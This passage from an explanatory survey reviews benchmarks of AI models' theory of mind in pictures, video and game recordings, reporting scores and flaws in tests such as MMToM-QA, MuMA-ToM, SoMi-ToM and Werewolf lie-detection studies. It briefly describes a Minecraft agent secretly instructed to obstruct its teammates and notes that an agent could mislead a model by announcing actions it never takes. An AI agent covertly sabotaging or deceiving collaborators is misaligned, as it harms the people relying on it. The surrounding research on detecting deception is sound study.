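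The conversation also helps the model. After the model answers a question about what Leo's mother believes, the next turn confirms or corrects the answer by stating that she still thinks he wants the race car. Later questions therefore start from a belief that the text has already stated.

There is little sign that models had memorised the originals. Claude Opus 4.7 got 79% of the 28 original text-complete stories right without pictures, less than its 93% on the new ones. The new stories may be easier, though, because Gemini sometimes gave away the answer when writing them and the reviewers may not have caught every case.

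Models did worse when they needed the pictures. Claude still beat the volunteers overall, mainly on moral judgements and non-literal speech, but the volunteers did better on stories about what someone perceives (69% against 61%) and what someone intends (40% against 27%). In one of the original stories, a father is packing a snack for his daughter Marie, who asks for "the big cookie". He can see a small and a medium cookie, but not the large one on a shelf. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the large one.

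This test is close to the Director Task, but it asks what the father will do, so the error can't come from reading the request as being about the model's own view. When Chen and colleagues revealed that he packs the medium cookie and asked why, models answered that the big one might be too large for a snack. The models may have misjudged his line of sight or failed to take it into account.

### A photograph test that models can pass without the photographs

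Al Nazi and colleagues built a larger test, CulturalToM-VQA, from 394 photographs of social scenes in many countries. It has 5,095 questions with four options each, covering emotions, false beliefs, irony, breaches of social norms and other topics. The researchers tested ten open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored highest, at 93.9%, and people scored 98% on a sample.

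False belief was the hardest topic, with scores ranging from 19% for the weakest model to 83% for the strongest. A photograph shows a single moment, so it can't show that a person missed an earlier event, and the question has to state what the person doesn't know. The model then has to answer from the person's limited knowledge rather than from what the picture shows. It has little need to infer what the person knows from what they could perceive, which is the inference that makes the locker-room photograph difficult.

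The high overall scores are weaker evidence of visual reasoning than they seem. When the researchers removed the photographs, Qwen2.5-VL still answered 90% to 95% of questions correctly, depending on the source of the photographs. Including them raised its scores by at most 2.5 percentage points. But the scores of Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model, fell from around 60% to below 40% without the photographs.

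GPT-4.1 wrote the scene descriptions, the questions and all four options, with instructions to make the wrong answers close to correct. Human reviewers then checked the results. They also removed material that showed people in undignified ways, so the right answer tends to be the pleasant one. A model asked what a group of children feels can reject "disappointment" without using the image. Al Nazi and colleagues think training models to be helpful and safe strengthens this preference for positive answers.

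This shortcut may also contribute to the low false-belief scores, since "she is mistaken" is less often the pleasant option. The comparison without photographs combines all the topics, so it can't show whether the shortcut has this effect.

A low score can be misleading too. InternVL-3.5's accuracy fell from 88% to 32% when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, because it was running out of its 256-token allowance before it gave an answer. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 92%.

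### Searching for things in a simulated home

Video can show how a belief arises. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 134 videos, made in a household simulator, in which a person looks for everyday objects, performing 36 actions on average. Each of its 600 questions comes with a clip, a written account of where things are and what the person did, and two possible answers. Neither answer is certain, but one is much more probable.

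Suppose Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine and is about to open the fridge. She probably thinks there is wine in it, whether or not there is, so the researchers could compare cases in which her belief is true with cases in which it is false. The viewer has to infer her belief from what she does, because the video doesn't show how she formed it. Nobody moves the wine behind her back, as Anne does with the marble.

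The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance at 50. The last column is for a system the researchers built using a method called inverse planning.

| | People | GPT-4V | Inverse planning (BIP-ALM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: about to open a container that holds the object | 95.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| Belief: about to open a container that does not hold it | 96.7 | 13.0 | 68.0 |
| Belief: passed a container earlier without checking it | 100 | 59.0 | 85.0 |
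| Goal, when the person's belief is true | 90.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| Goal, when the person's belief is false | 91.7 | 26.7 | 77.3 |
| Goal, after opening a container and taking nothing | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Goal, judged from where the person is heading | 88.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 44.0 | 76.7 |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision-language model at the time, scored 94% on questions about true beliefs and 13% on questions about false ones. A program that always assumed people believe the truth would score 100% on the first type and 0% on the second. If the test had covered only true beliefs, GPT-4V would have scored about as well as people.

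Another shortcut is to assume that whoever is about to open a container thinks the object is inside. A model could answer every case of both kinds correctly this way without knowing the person's goal. The third type of question tests for this shortcut, because somebody who walks past a cabinet and never goes back probably thinks the object is not there.

GPT-4V also scored far below chance on one type of goal question, at 4%. In these clips, the person opens a container, looks in and closes it again, so they must want something that isn't there. The researchers suspect that GPT-4V treated only the objects inside as possible goals.

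### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and a belief and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and works out which goal and belief would make those actions sensible. For a goal $g$, a belief $b$ and actions $a_1$ to $a_T$,

$$P(g, b \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto P(g, b)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid g, b)$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the goal and belief before the person did anything. Each of the other factors is the probability of one action for someone with that goal and belief.

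Say a woman wants a beer and walks to the cabinet. Most people keep beer in the fridge, so the prior might be 0.8 for "she thinks it is in the fridge" and 0.2 for "she thinks it is in the cabinet". She would walk to the cabinet with probability 0.9 if she thought the beer was there, and 0.1 if she thought it was in the fridge. Then

$$P(\text{cabinet} \mid \text{walks to cabinet}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

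One action has raised the probability of the unusual belief from 20% to 69%. Suppose she also passed the fridge without opening it, which has a probability of 0.9 if she thinks the beer is in the cabinet and 0.2 if she thinks it is in the fridge. The two products become 0.162 and 0.016, and the probability rises to 91%. The third type of question in MMToM-QA requires this kind of reasoning.

The calculation never uses the beer's actual location, only what she has seen, so it can't confuse her belief with the facts as GPT-4V did. In the full version, her belief changes at each step according to what she could observe, so after seeing that the cabinet was empty, she would no longer believe the beer might be there.

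In a realistic home, the hard part is estimating how probable each action is. Earlier systems needed a hand-built planner for this. Jin and colleagues translated the video and text into symbols such as "the apple is in the fridge", then had a small language model estimate the probabilities. They had trained this model on 1,000 other simulated videos, labelled with people's goals and beliefs. Their system, BIP-ALM, beat GPT-4V by more than 30 points with a much smaller language model, but scored 16 points below people. Among other weaknesses, it could not fill in things the video did not show.

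### Lies and honest mistakes

MMToM-QA has one person per video, so nobody in it can deceive anybody else. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of simulated home in *MuMA-ToM*, which has 225 interactions between two people and 900 three-option questions. They split the information between text and video. In some cases, the text gives a conversation and the video shows what happened next, so a viewer needs both.

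In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica tells him to try the bedroom cabinet. He finds nothing there. She may have lied, or she may have tried to help and been wrong. Her advice fits both explanations equally well, so the question has to specify either what she knows or what she intends. Here, the question is what she is trying to do if she knows what is in the cabinet, and the answer is that she is trying to hinder him.

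Other questions give the intention and test whether the model can infer the belief. In one, Mary tells John that the beer is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Assuming she was trying to hinder him, the model has to say where she thought the beer was least likely to be. The answer is the coffee table, since she must have meant to send him to the wrong place and helped him by accident. A third kind of question is about what one person thinks the other wants.

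People answered 93.5% of the questions correctly on average, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general model in 2024, scored 56.4% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. Most models could work out a belief when they were told the person was helping. They failed much more often when the person was hindering, and couldn't reliably tell deliberate obstruction from a failed attempt to help. LLaVA 1.6, an open-weight model, scored 94% on beliefs but 37% on intentions, where guessing would score 33%.

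The MuMA-ToM paper also introduces LIMP, a version of inverse planning for two people. LIMP uses what people say as well as what they do, and each hypothesis now combines a belief, an intention to help or hinder, and a view of what the other person wants. GPT-4o estimates how probable each action and remark would be under each hypothesis. For example, a woman who has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder her housemate is unlikely to tell him it's there.

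LIMP scored 76.6%, 26 points higher than GPT-4o answering the questions directly. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of the actions raised its score only to 53.2%, so misreading the video was not its main problem. Shi and colleagues explain that models are much better at writing a lie for someone with a given belief and intention than at recognising one. Inverse planning replaces the recognition task with a series of these writing tasks.

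### Reruns in 2026

Researchers have since returned to both tests. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses written narratives of the events. An AI model translates each narrative into a formal planning language, and an ordinary program then executes the actions one by one and records the state of the home after each. The model then uses this record to answer the question. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) adds a separate store of evidence for each character to an inverse-planning system. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

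| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | 69.4 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o, with a program tracking events | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a program tracking events | 90.9 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o, inverse planning with an evidence store for each character | 95.0 | 92.6 |

A model from 2024 does about as well as people on both tests when it has the right structure around it. The newest model Yi and colleagues tested is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the chain-of-thought scores are little evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 could do unaided.

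By 2025, confusing belief with reality was no longer the main problem on MMToM-QA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93.3% of the belief questions correctly with a chain of thought. If the three types of belief question count equally, it got at least 80% of the false-belief questions right, compared with GPT-4V's 13%. It scored 51.5% on the goal questions, about the same as guessing.

Yi and colleagues argue that these benchmarks mainly test whether a model can parse a narrative and keep track of events, and require little reasoning about beliefs. GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA rose to 77.4% when it had the parsed events, and to 88.3% when it also had the program's record of states. They describe this as close to human performance, based on the 82.5% scored by people who had only the text. People who also saw the video scored 93%.

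Their argument depends on what counts as tracking events. The program records each person's perceptual access, meaning which objects they have seen and which remarks they have heard. In a Sally-Anne task, once the program has recorded that Sally saw the marble only in the basket, little reasoning about belief remains. The results therefore show that models benefit when a program works out who saw what, but not that the questions don't require theory of mind.

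The remaining errors are also evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's failures and found that in 27, the model reasoned incorrectly from a correct record. In one, Karen opens the microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

### What else can produce a correct answer

Liao and colleagues tested more directly whether a system separates belief from fact. They took 50 written scenarios and varied both where an object ended up and whether the character had access to the move. The system without a separate store for each character always identified the object's real location, but when the character had missed the move, it named the right belief only 22% of the time. Adding the store raised this to 99%, and raised a stricter score for each set of four scenario variations from 12% to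 96%. Because the variations include both true and false beliefs, a fixed rule such as "name the first location" would not do well. The scenarios are text, so the test does not measure whether a system can see who was watching.

The pictures matter more in some tests than in others. The text alone is enough, by design, for about two-thirds of CoMMET's stories. On MMToM-QA, people scored 82.5% from the text, 68.9% from the video and 93.0% from both, so they combined the two. GPT-4 scored 48% from the text and GPT-4V scored 44% with the video added, so the models of that time did not. On CulturalToM-VQA, the newer Qwen models hardly needed the pictures.

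The form of the options can matter as much. In *MovieGraph-ToM*, Wei, Ni and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 96.4% of single-choice questions about films correctly but only 70.8% of multiple-choice ones. GPT-4o mini fell from 93.8% to 35.4%. The researchers attribute both drops to wrong options that are too well crafted for the model to dismiss at a glance. If some of the multiple-choice questions have several right answers, as the name suggests, guessing would also succeed less often, which would account for part of the drops.

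The program that controls a simulated person also records what that person believes, but real people's beliefs are harder to establish. Jin and colleagues made a smaller set of 40 videos in which three people steered the character, and BIP-ALM's results carried over to it. In *Investigating Theory of Mind Capabilities in Multimodal Large Language Models*, van Groenestijn, Raman and Kober (2024) asked 13 people to think aloud while they looked for objects in a simulated house. In half the rounds, the objects were no longer where the participants had left them. Three OpenAI models had to mark each moment when a participant's belief about an object's location changed, using the video, a transcript of the participant's words, or both. The researchers measured how far these predictions agreed with one another, which doesn't show whether they matched what the participants believed.

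## Beliefs and goals in films and everyday video

There is no record of what the people in a home video believe, and for a film there is at most the writer's idea of what a character was thinking. Researchers still use natural video because it has features that simulated homes lack, such as faces, tones of voice and groups of people who know each other.

*R3-VQA* (2025), a benchmark built from YouTube clips, gives as an example a few seconds of a 2014 football match. One man holds out his hand for a handshake, but the other man doesn't notice and shakes hands with somebody else. To hide this, the first man puts his hand on his own head, as if he had meant to do that all along. A third man works out what he is hiding and pats him on the shoulder.

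It also shows a drawback of natural video, since viewers agree that the first man was embarrassed but nobody asked him to confirm it. Natural video also offers more shortcuts. An actor's face or a line of dialogue can reveal the answer, and a model may already know the film. In a preliminary experiment, the R3-VQA researchers found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had been trained on many popular films and television shows.

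### Guessing what a camera wearer believes

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from cameras that people wore while they cooked, gardened or worked. The viewer watches up to a chosen moment and answers multiple-choice questions about the wearer's goal, belief and next actions. The test has 1,039 questions on 785 clips.

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the correct answers. It read a written account of the whole clip, picked a moment, and noted what the wearer did next and what belief would explain it. In the example the researchers gave it, someone picks up scissors and trims a thread before putting it through a needle, so the belief is that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote the wrong options from the account of events before that moment. The researchers discarded questions that language models could answer from the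 options alone and checked the rest by hand.

People chose the right goal nearly 90% of the time, the right belief 70% of the time and the right next actions 77% of the time. Most of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, scored more than 80% on goals when given enough context, but the best scored a little over 50% on beliefs and actions. Random guessing would score 33% on goals and 25% on beliefs and actions. On beliefs, people closed 60% of the gap between chance and a perfect score, and the best models closed about a third of it.

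The human score of 70% limits what the belief questions can measure. Some of the 30% of answers marked wrong must be human error, but some probably come from questions where another belief explains the behaviour just as well. The answer key can't be used to separate these cases, because it is also an inference from what the wearer did next. A model that scored 85% might be better than people at working out beliefs, or it might be better at predicting what GPT-4 Turbo would write. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues suggest also comparing a model's choices with the spread of human choices, which would avoid treating one belief as the only correct one.

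The human figure is also imprecise. It comes from four people who answered 225 questions of all three types while watching at 1.5 times normal speed. If a third of the questions were about beliefs, the standard error is about five percentage points. People did no better with 30 seconds of video than with five. They may have scored higher on next actions partly because some clips ended slightly late and showed the start of the next action.

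The test has another limit as a measure of theory of mind. The camera shows roughly what the wearer saw, so a model that confuses its own knowledge with the wearer's will seldom answer wrongly as a result. Some questions do require memory of what the wearer has seen. For example, someone who checked the oil in a lawnmower earlier won't now believe that it is low.

### Recordings with a known saboteur

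Researchers can know the goals of AI agents in a recording for certain, unlike those of people in everyday video, because they can assign the goals themselves. For *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three agents play Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make things from them. The agents had to work together to make boats, chests and other objects. In 15 of the 35 recordings, one agent, Jane, had secret instructions to delay the others, for instance by talking about something irrelevant.

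In the first-person part, the model takes the role of one agent and answers questions about which materials or tools it believes it or another agent has. It receives screenshots, the dialogue and the game's messages. In the third-person part, it watches a subtitled video of the whole task and answers questions about what the group was trying to make and who did what. All questions have three options. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and both model rows use a chain of thought except where noted.

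| | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 82.9 |
| Average of the models tested | 49.9 | 66.9 (with and without a chain of thought) |

The average gap between models and people was 40 points on first-person questions and 26 on third-person questions, but these gaps are weak evidence about theory of mind. The first-person questions ask what the model believes an agent has, and the answers are checked against the game's record of what the agent had. A model therefore needs to keep count of logs and planks, but doesn't have to distinguish anyone's belief from the facts. The third-person questions are about the group's goal and visible actions. None of the question types asks whether Jane is obstructing the others, although the researchers know she has this hidden intention because they gave it to her.

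Models often treated an announced plan as if the agent had carried it out. For example, when an agent said it would collect three logs and later reported two, the model might still count three, even though the prompt included a warning against this mistake. An agent could therefore mislead such a model by announcing an action and not doing it.

### What the picture adds to the dialogue

Films have far more dialogue than recordings of household tasks, so a model might work out what the characters think without looking at them. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the picture helps. It has 2,335 four-option questions about 168 short films, most 10 to 20 minutes long. The questions cover seven kinds of mental state or ability: knowledge, emotions, desires, beliefs, intentions, percepts (what a character can see or hear) and non-literal communication, such as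 sarcasm or deception. One question is why a woman didn't protect herself from a man. The answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on the short stretch of film that each question is about. The models are open-weight and date from 2024 and early 2025. In the first column, the models had only the question and the answer options.

| | No film or transcript | Transcript | Transcript and picture |
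|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 40.1 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3 | 45.4 | 51.8 |
| LongVA 7B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | – | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-Video 72B | – | 62.1 | 67.7 |

Including the picture raised scores by 3 to 9 points. Three people who watched the films with sound, from the beginning up to the relevant moment, averaged 86.3% on a sample of 100 questions. Giving the models this longer context usually lowered their scores slightly.

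LLaVA-Video 7B got 40% right without any information about the film, so most of its 52% score could have come from the wording of the options, despite an unusually careful check for this problem. While annotators wrote the wrong options, a language model tried to answer each question six times without the film, with the options in a different order each time. If it succeeded at least five times, the annotator saw a warning that the options were biased. In an earlier pilot without this check, the four smaller models guessed 55% to 61% of the answers correctly.

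The gain from the picture is also hard to interpret. In a sample of 50 films, the automatic transcripts missed or credited to the wrong speaker about 36% of the speech by duration. Working out what each character knows depends on knowing who said what, so the picture may partly be making up for a bad transcript. The picture also includes any on-screen subtitles, which most of the non-English films had. In the non-English films, the picture added almost 9 points on average for the six models in the table, compared with less than 6 in the English films. On the other hand, the models received only 64 frames, however long the clip, so they could miss a brief glance.

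Among the smaller models, questions about beliefs and percepts had the lowest scores.

### Mime, where there is no dialogue

Mime has no dialogue and few objects. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, recorded the movements of two actors as they mimed 86 actions, such as shooting a basketball or playing the violin. They transferred the movements to animated characters, which let them change the background without changing the movement.

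On a blank background, people recognised 99.6% of the actions when they had four options and 89.5% when they answered in their own words. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the six models, scored 52.3% with options and 19.8% without. Its score without options rose to 51.2% with a matching background, such as a basketball court for the basketball shot, and fell to 12.8% with a misleading one. Human scores hardly changed with the background. The models were almost perfect with options on ordinary footage of the same kinds of action, so they had probably relied on the court and the ball more than on the player's movements.

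These questions don't involve beliefs. In *MimeQA*, also from 2025, Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues went further by asking about whole performances, with 806 open-ended questions on 101 YouTube videos. One question is why a man gets a woman to look the other way, and the answer is that he wants to steal her food. Another performance contains one of the few pranks in any of these benchmarks, in which someone leaves a heavy imaginary object where a person reading a book will trip over it.

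The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Pro answering from the question alone.

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the imaginary object or activity is | 89.8 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.4 |
| Intention and behaviour | 87.3 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Theory of mind, over the whole video | 93.3 | 45.3 | 54.7 | 32.0 |
| All questions | 86.0 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 15.5 |

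Gemini seemed to do better on theory of mind than on identifying an object, but it answered nearly a third of the theory-of-mind questions without the video, because questions about a whole performance tend to describe more of the plot. One asks how a group of people would feel at the end, and the answer is tired and disappointed after losing a race. A model can partly answer a question like this by guessing which feelings are common at the end of a story.

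Many wrong answers about motives began when the model misidentified an object. In one video, a girl throws a firecracker that a boy doesn't notice, and he is hurt. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that a flowerpot had fallen on his head. That account leaves out the girl's action and the boy's ignorance of it, so it gives no basis for inferring either person's state of mind. Problems with imaginary objects made up 40% of the errors that the researchers classified for this model. The mime scores therefore show that models of that period depended heavily on words and props, but not how well they would have reasoned about the characters if they had understood the gestures.

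### Checking a whole chain of causes

R3-VQA was designed to detect when a model correctly identifies what someone feels but not what caused the feeling. Experts drew causal chains for its 316 clips, connecting events with beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions. GPT-4o then wrote questions about every event and mental state in a chain and about the steps between them, and the experts checked the questions. A model gets credit for a chain only if it answers every question about that chain correctly.

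*Read the Room* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, developed this dataset into R3-Bench. The paper illustrates a chain with a scene from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Sheldon asks to sleep at Penny's, claiming it will help her miss Leonard less. He is actually frightened after a nightmare, and Penny asks whether he had a bad dream. A model that accepts Sheldon's explanation will get his intention wrong and may then misunderstand Penny's question.

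In the 2025 study, GPT-4o answered 83.1% of the individual questions correctly but only 29.4% of the chains. People scored 90.9% and 41.9%. The R3-VQA researchers take the low chain scores as evidence that models reason inconsistently, but all-or-nothing scoring lowers everyone's score, as it did with CoMMET's stories. There are about 14 questions per chain. If errors were independent and every chain had 14 questions, GPT-4o would get

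$$0.831^{14} \approx 0.07$$

or 7% of chains right, and people would get 26%. Both did better than this. Chains vary in length and the short ones are easier, so the comparison is rough, but 29% is not a sign that GPT-4o contradicted itself more than its ordinary error rate would predict.

GPT-4o trailed people by more on questions about mental states than on questions about visible events. It scored 82.6% on beliefs (people scored 90.0%), 77.6% on intentions (89.2%) and 64.6% on emotions (86.7%). On visible events, it scored 89.9%, two points below people.

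R3-VQA also includes questions that people wrote to defeat Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers kept only those it answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 53.8% on these questions and people scored 80.1%, while guessing would score 20%. Choosing questions this way guarantees that the test is hard for Gemini, and probably makes it harder for any model with similar weaknesses. Newer results are scarce. *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 71.0% on R3-Bench's chain questions and 33.0% on its harder, human-written ones.

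### The shopper in the balaclava

Hu and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to a false-belief test in natural video. Its 258 videos average six minutes and are mostly short dramas and clips from films and television series. The largest group of questions is about what one person thinks another believes or feels, often at a moment before the truth comes out.

In one video, a man in the kitchenware aisle of a shop puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver. A woman sees him and is frightened, but he doesn't realise she has taken him for a robber. She sprays him and calls him a bad person, and he protests that he is there to buy things. The question is what the man thinks the woman thinks of him before she sprays him.

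The right answer is that he believes the woman sees him as an ordinary shopper who happens to be wearing a balaclava, and that she feels neutral about him. He has missed her alarm, so his belief about her belief is false. The tempting wrong answer, which describes what she really thinks, is that she thinks he is trying to intimidate her with the balaclava and the knife, and that he believes she feels threatened.

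Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model in the study, chose the tempting answer. It reasoned that the woman had sprayed the man and called him a bad person, so he must have believed that she felt threatened. But she hadn't done either yet at the moment in question. The later part of the scene supports the other answer, because his protest suggests that the spray surprised him.

Hu and colleagues found that models often use information from later in a video to answer questions about an earlier moment, the same mistake as naming the marble's real location in the Sally-Anne task. Some of their questions come in pairs, one about the time before an event and one about the time after it. Models more often got only the later question right than only the earlier one. When the researchers examined the reasoning of two Qwen models, they found that using later information was the most common cause of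 error on the earlier questions.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, scored 52.1% on these questions about nested beliefs and feelings, compared with 84.5% for people and 25% for guessing. On questions about hidden intentions, GPT-5.5 scored 71.9% and people scored 95.0%, although people were apparently tested on only 20 questions and got 19 right.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They received no sound and 64 frames, about one every six seconds for a six-minute video, while the people presumably heard the dialogue. With subtitles, GPT-5.5's score on the nested questions rose to 57.0%, still more than 27 points below the human score.

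### Which questions are hardest

The table shows percentage scores on the tests that separate kinds of mental state, with human scores in brackets. The last column covers second-order beliefs and feelings.

| | Goal | Intention | Belief | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoToM, best models of 2024 | above 80 (90) | – | about 50 (70) | – |
| SoMi-ToM, GPT-4o | 91.4 (100) | – | – | – |
| R3-VQA, GPT-4o | – | 77.6 (89.2) | 82.6 (90.0) | – |
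| MimeQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 31.6 (87.3) | – | – |
| AffToM, GPT-5.5 | – | 71.9 (95.0) | – | 52.1 (84.5) |

Goals were the easiest mental state for models to identify in the studies that tested them. A person's goal usually stays the same for minutes, so almost any part of the clip gives evidence of it, whereas a belief can depend on a single glance. But in MMToM-QA, which is set in simulated homes, goals were harder than beliefs for some models.

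Whether beliefs are harder than intentions depends on the test. EgoToM's belief questions are hard partly because every wrong answer fits the camera wearer's real goal, so a model can't use the goal to rule any out. In R3-VQA, GPT-4o did better on beliefs than on intentions, and worst on emotions. Some of R3-VQA's belief questions ask only for a person's impression, such as a woman's opinion that a man is very manly. These differ from questions about false beliefs, for which none of these studies reports a separate score.

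Nested questions seem to be the hardest, since both humans and GPT-5.5 scored lowest on them in AffToM. However, many of AffToM's nested questions combine a belief with a feeling, and the model must get both right, so some of the difficulty may come from judging emotions.

Most of these scores are for models from 2024 and 2025 and may be far below what current models can do, as happened with the shell game. GPT-5.5 is the most recent leading model in any of the studies, and none tested GPT-6 or its successors. GPT-5.5 did well at the shell game, so its errors about who believes what are probably not all due to an inability to follow events in video.

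## Lies, hidden roles and silent signals in games

Nobody can say for certain what the people in films and home videos were thinking. Recordings of games avoid this problem. Social deduction games give some players a secret role and a reason to lie about it. In Werewolf, for example, the werewolves pose as villagers while the villagers try to find them. Researchers who know the players' roles can compare what each player said with what that player knew.

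### How the rules settle who is lying

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game. During the night, the players close their eyes, and some take turns secretly looking at or swapping cards. The Seer, for example, may look at another player's card. Then everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate, and the villagers win if they eliminate a werewolf.

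Because cards can move during the night, a player's first and last cards don't fully settle what that player knew. The researchers therefore wrote down every night action by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these notes, the rules and the transcript to label each statement as true, false or neutral. In a larger study with the same main title, the group expresses the labelling rule as

$$\text{label}(\varphi; K_s^t) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } K_s^t \models \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if } K_s^t \models \neg\varphi \\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

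Here $\varphi$ is the claim, $K_s^t$ is what speaker $s$ privately knows at time $t$, and $\models$ means "implies". A lie is a claim that contradicts what the speaker knows. Suppose the Seer looks at a card and sees a villager, someone then swaps the card, and the Seer says it is a villager. The claim is out of date, but its label is "true" because the Seer has a false belief and isn't lying.

The neutral label covers questions, guesses and opinions, including misleading ones. If a werewolf protects a partner by saying "I don't think Kaelan is a Werewolf", the statement is labelled neutral even though the speaker is trying to deceive. The labels therefore record lies about facts but not other ways of misleading people.

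### Models as judges of recorded players

In the larger study, 12 models from 2024 and 2025 labelled 2,360 statements. They received the rules and the conversation so far, but not the cards or the night actions. The table shows results for some of these models on 819 statements, mostly by novice players. The second column covers only factual claims, meaning statements with a true or false label. The last column gives the F1 score for lies, from 0 to 100.

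| | All statements (%) | Factual claims (%) | Lies (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral" | 84.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random answers | 33.5 | 33.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.3 | 39.4 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 26.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.7 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 33.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.2 | 68.5 | 0 |

Answering "neutral" every time beats all 12 models on the full set, because most of what people say in the game is neutral. Only 127 of the statements are factual claims. Llama-3-8B labelled 87 of these correctly but never identified a lie, so all 87 were true, and always answering "true" would do at least as well. GPT-4o was the best at finding lies, but labelled fewer factual claims correctly than random answers would.

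Kang and colleagues blame overcautious training and a lack of theory of mind. The wording of the task may also be responsible. They meant "neutral" for statements that the speaker couldn't know to be true or false, but a model that can't see the cards might use it for statements that it can't judge itself. That would be a sensible answer when somebody says "I'm a villager" early in a game and nobody has contradicted it. The study compares the models only with chance and other programs, so it is unclear how many of these lies a person could detect from the recordings.

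The first study tested whether seeing the speaker helped. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on factual claims, in per cent.

| | Novice players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| Transcript and one video frame | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Frame, describing the face first | 32.3 | 27.9 |
| Frame, describing the body first | 37.8 | 31.3 |

Removing the picture never lowered the model's accuracy and raised it for the experienced players. The first two rows differ by one statement for the novices and by 12 out of 147 for the experienced players. Kang and colleagues report that the model described faces and postures accurately but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Removing the earlier conversation had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy on the novices' claims from 39.4% to 13.4%.

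A still frame is a poor test of demeanour, because a glance or a hesitation takes time. Three frames gave 35.4%, and in the larger study a combination of face, body and voice information gave 15.0%. These results show that one small model from 2024 could not use such information, but the players' faces may still have revealed something.

### Hidden intent over hundreds of turns

A player may tell a lie early in a game and spend an hour defending it. *MISID* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from nine hours of strategy games with 154 to 555 turns each. A model must identify a player's role, decide whether the player is lying and explain the player's goal. Language models drafted the labels and four people checked them.

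Nine models that received video averaged 45.3% at detecting lies, and ten that received only text averaged 44.3%, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The text-only models did better at identifying roles (45.1% against 34.4%) and inferring hidden intent (34.2 against 29.7 out of 100). Lin and colleagues conclude that the video distracted the models from reasoning.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the text-only models received written descriptions of the players' behaviour as well as their speech. The two groups also contained different models, apart from three that appear in both. Each of those three inferred intent better from text, but by only one to eight points. Gemini 3 Flash, which received video, had the highest intent score of any unaided model, at 49.5. Many of the scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests only about 26 test cases, too few for small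 differences to mean much.

The intent score is also hard to interpret. A language model grades each explanation against a reference, and the score is capped if the tested model put the player on the wrong side or misjudged whether the player was lying. A model could therefore explain a player's aim well but get a low score because it misjudged the lie.

Lin and colleagues noticed that when a player's words conflicted with the video, the video models often described expressions or gestures that fitted the words but weren't there. A model that makes this mistake can't use a mismatch between speech and behaviour to detect a lie, because its description leaves out the mismatch.

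To prevent this, the researchers had a model describe the picture and the sound separately, without the transcript. Their system then searched the earlier turns for relevant facts and linked them into an explicit argument. This raised the text-only models' average intent score from 34.2 to 42.8. Their lie detection rose from 44.3% to 49.9%, which is still no better than chance.

### Lies in court and in the laboratory

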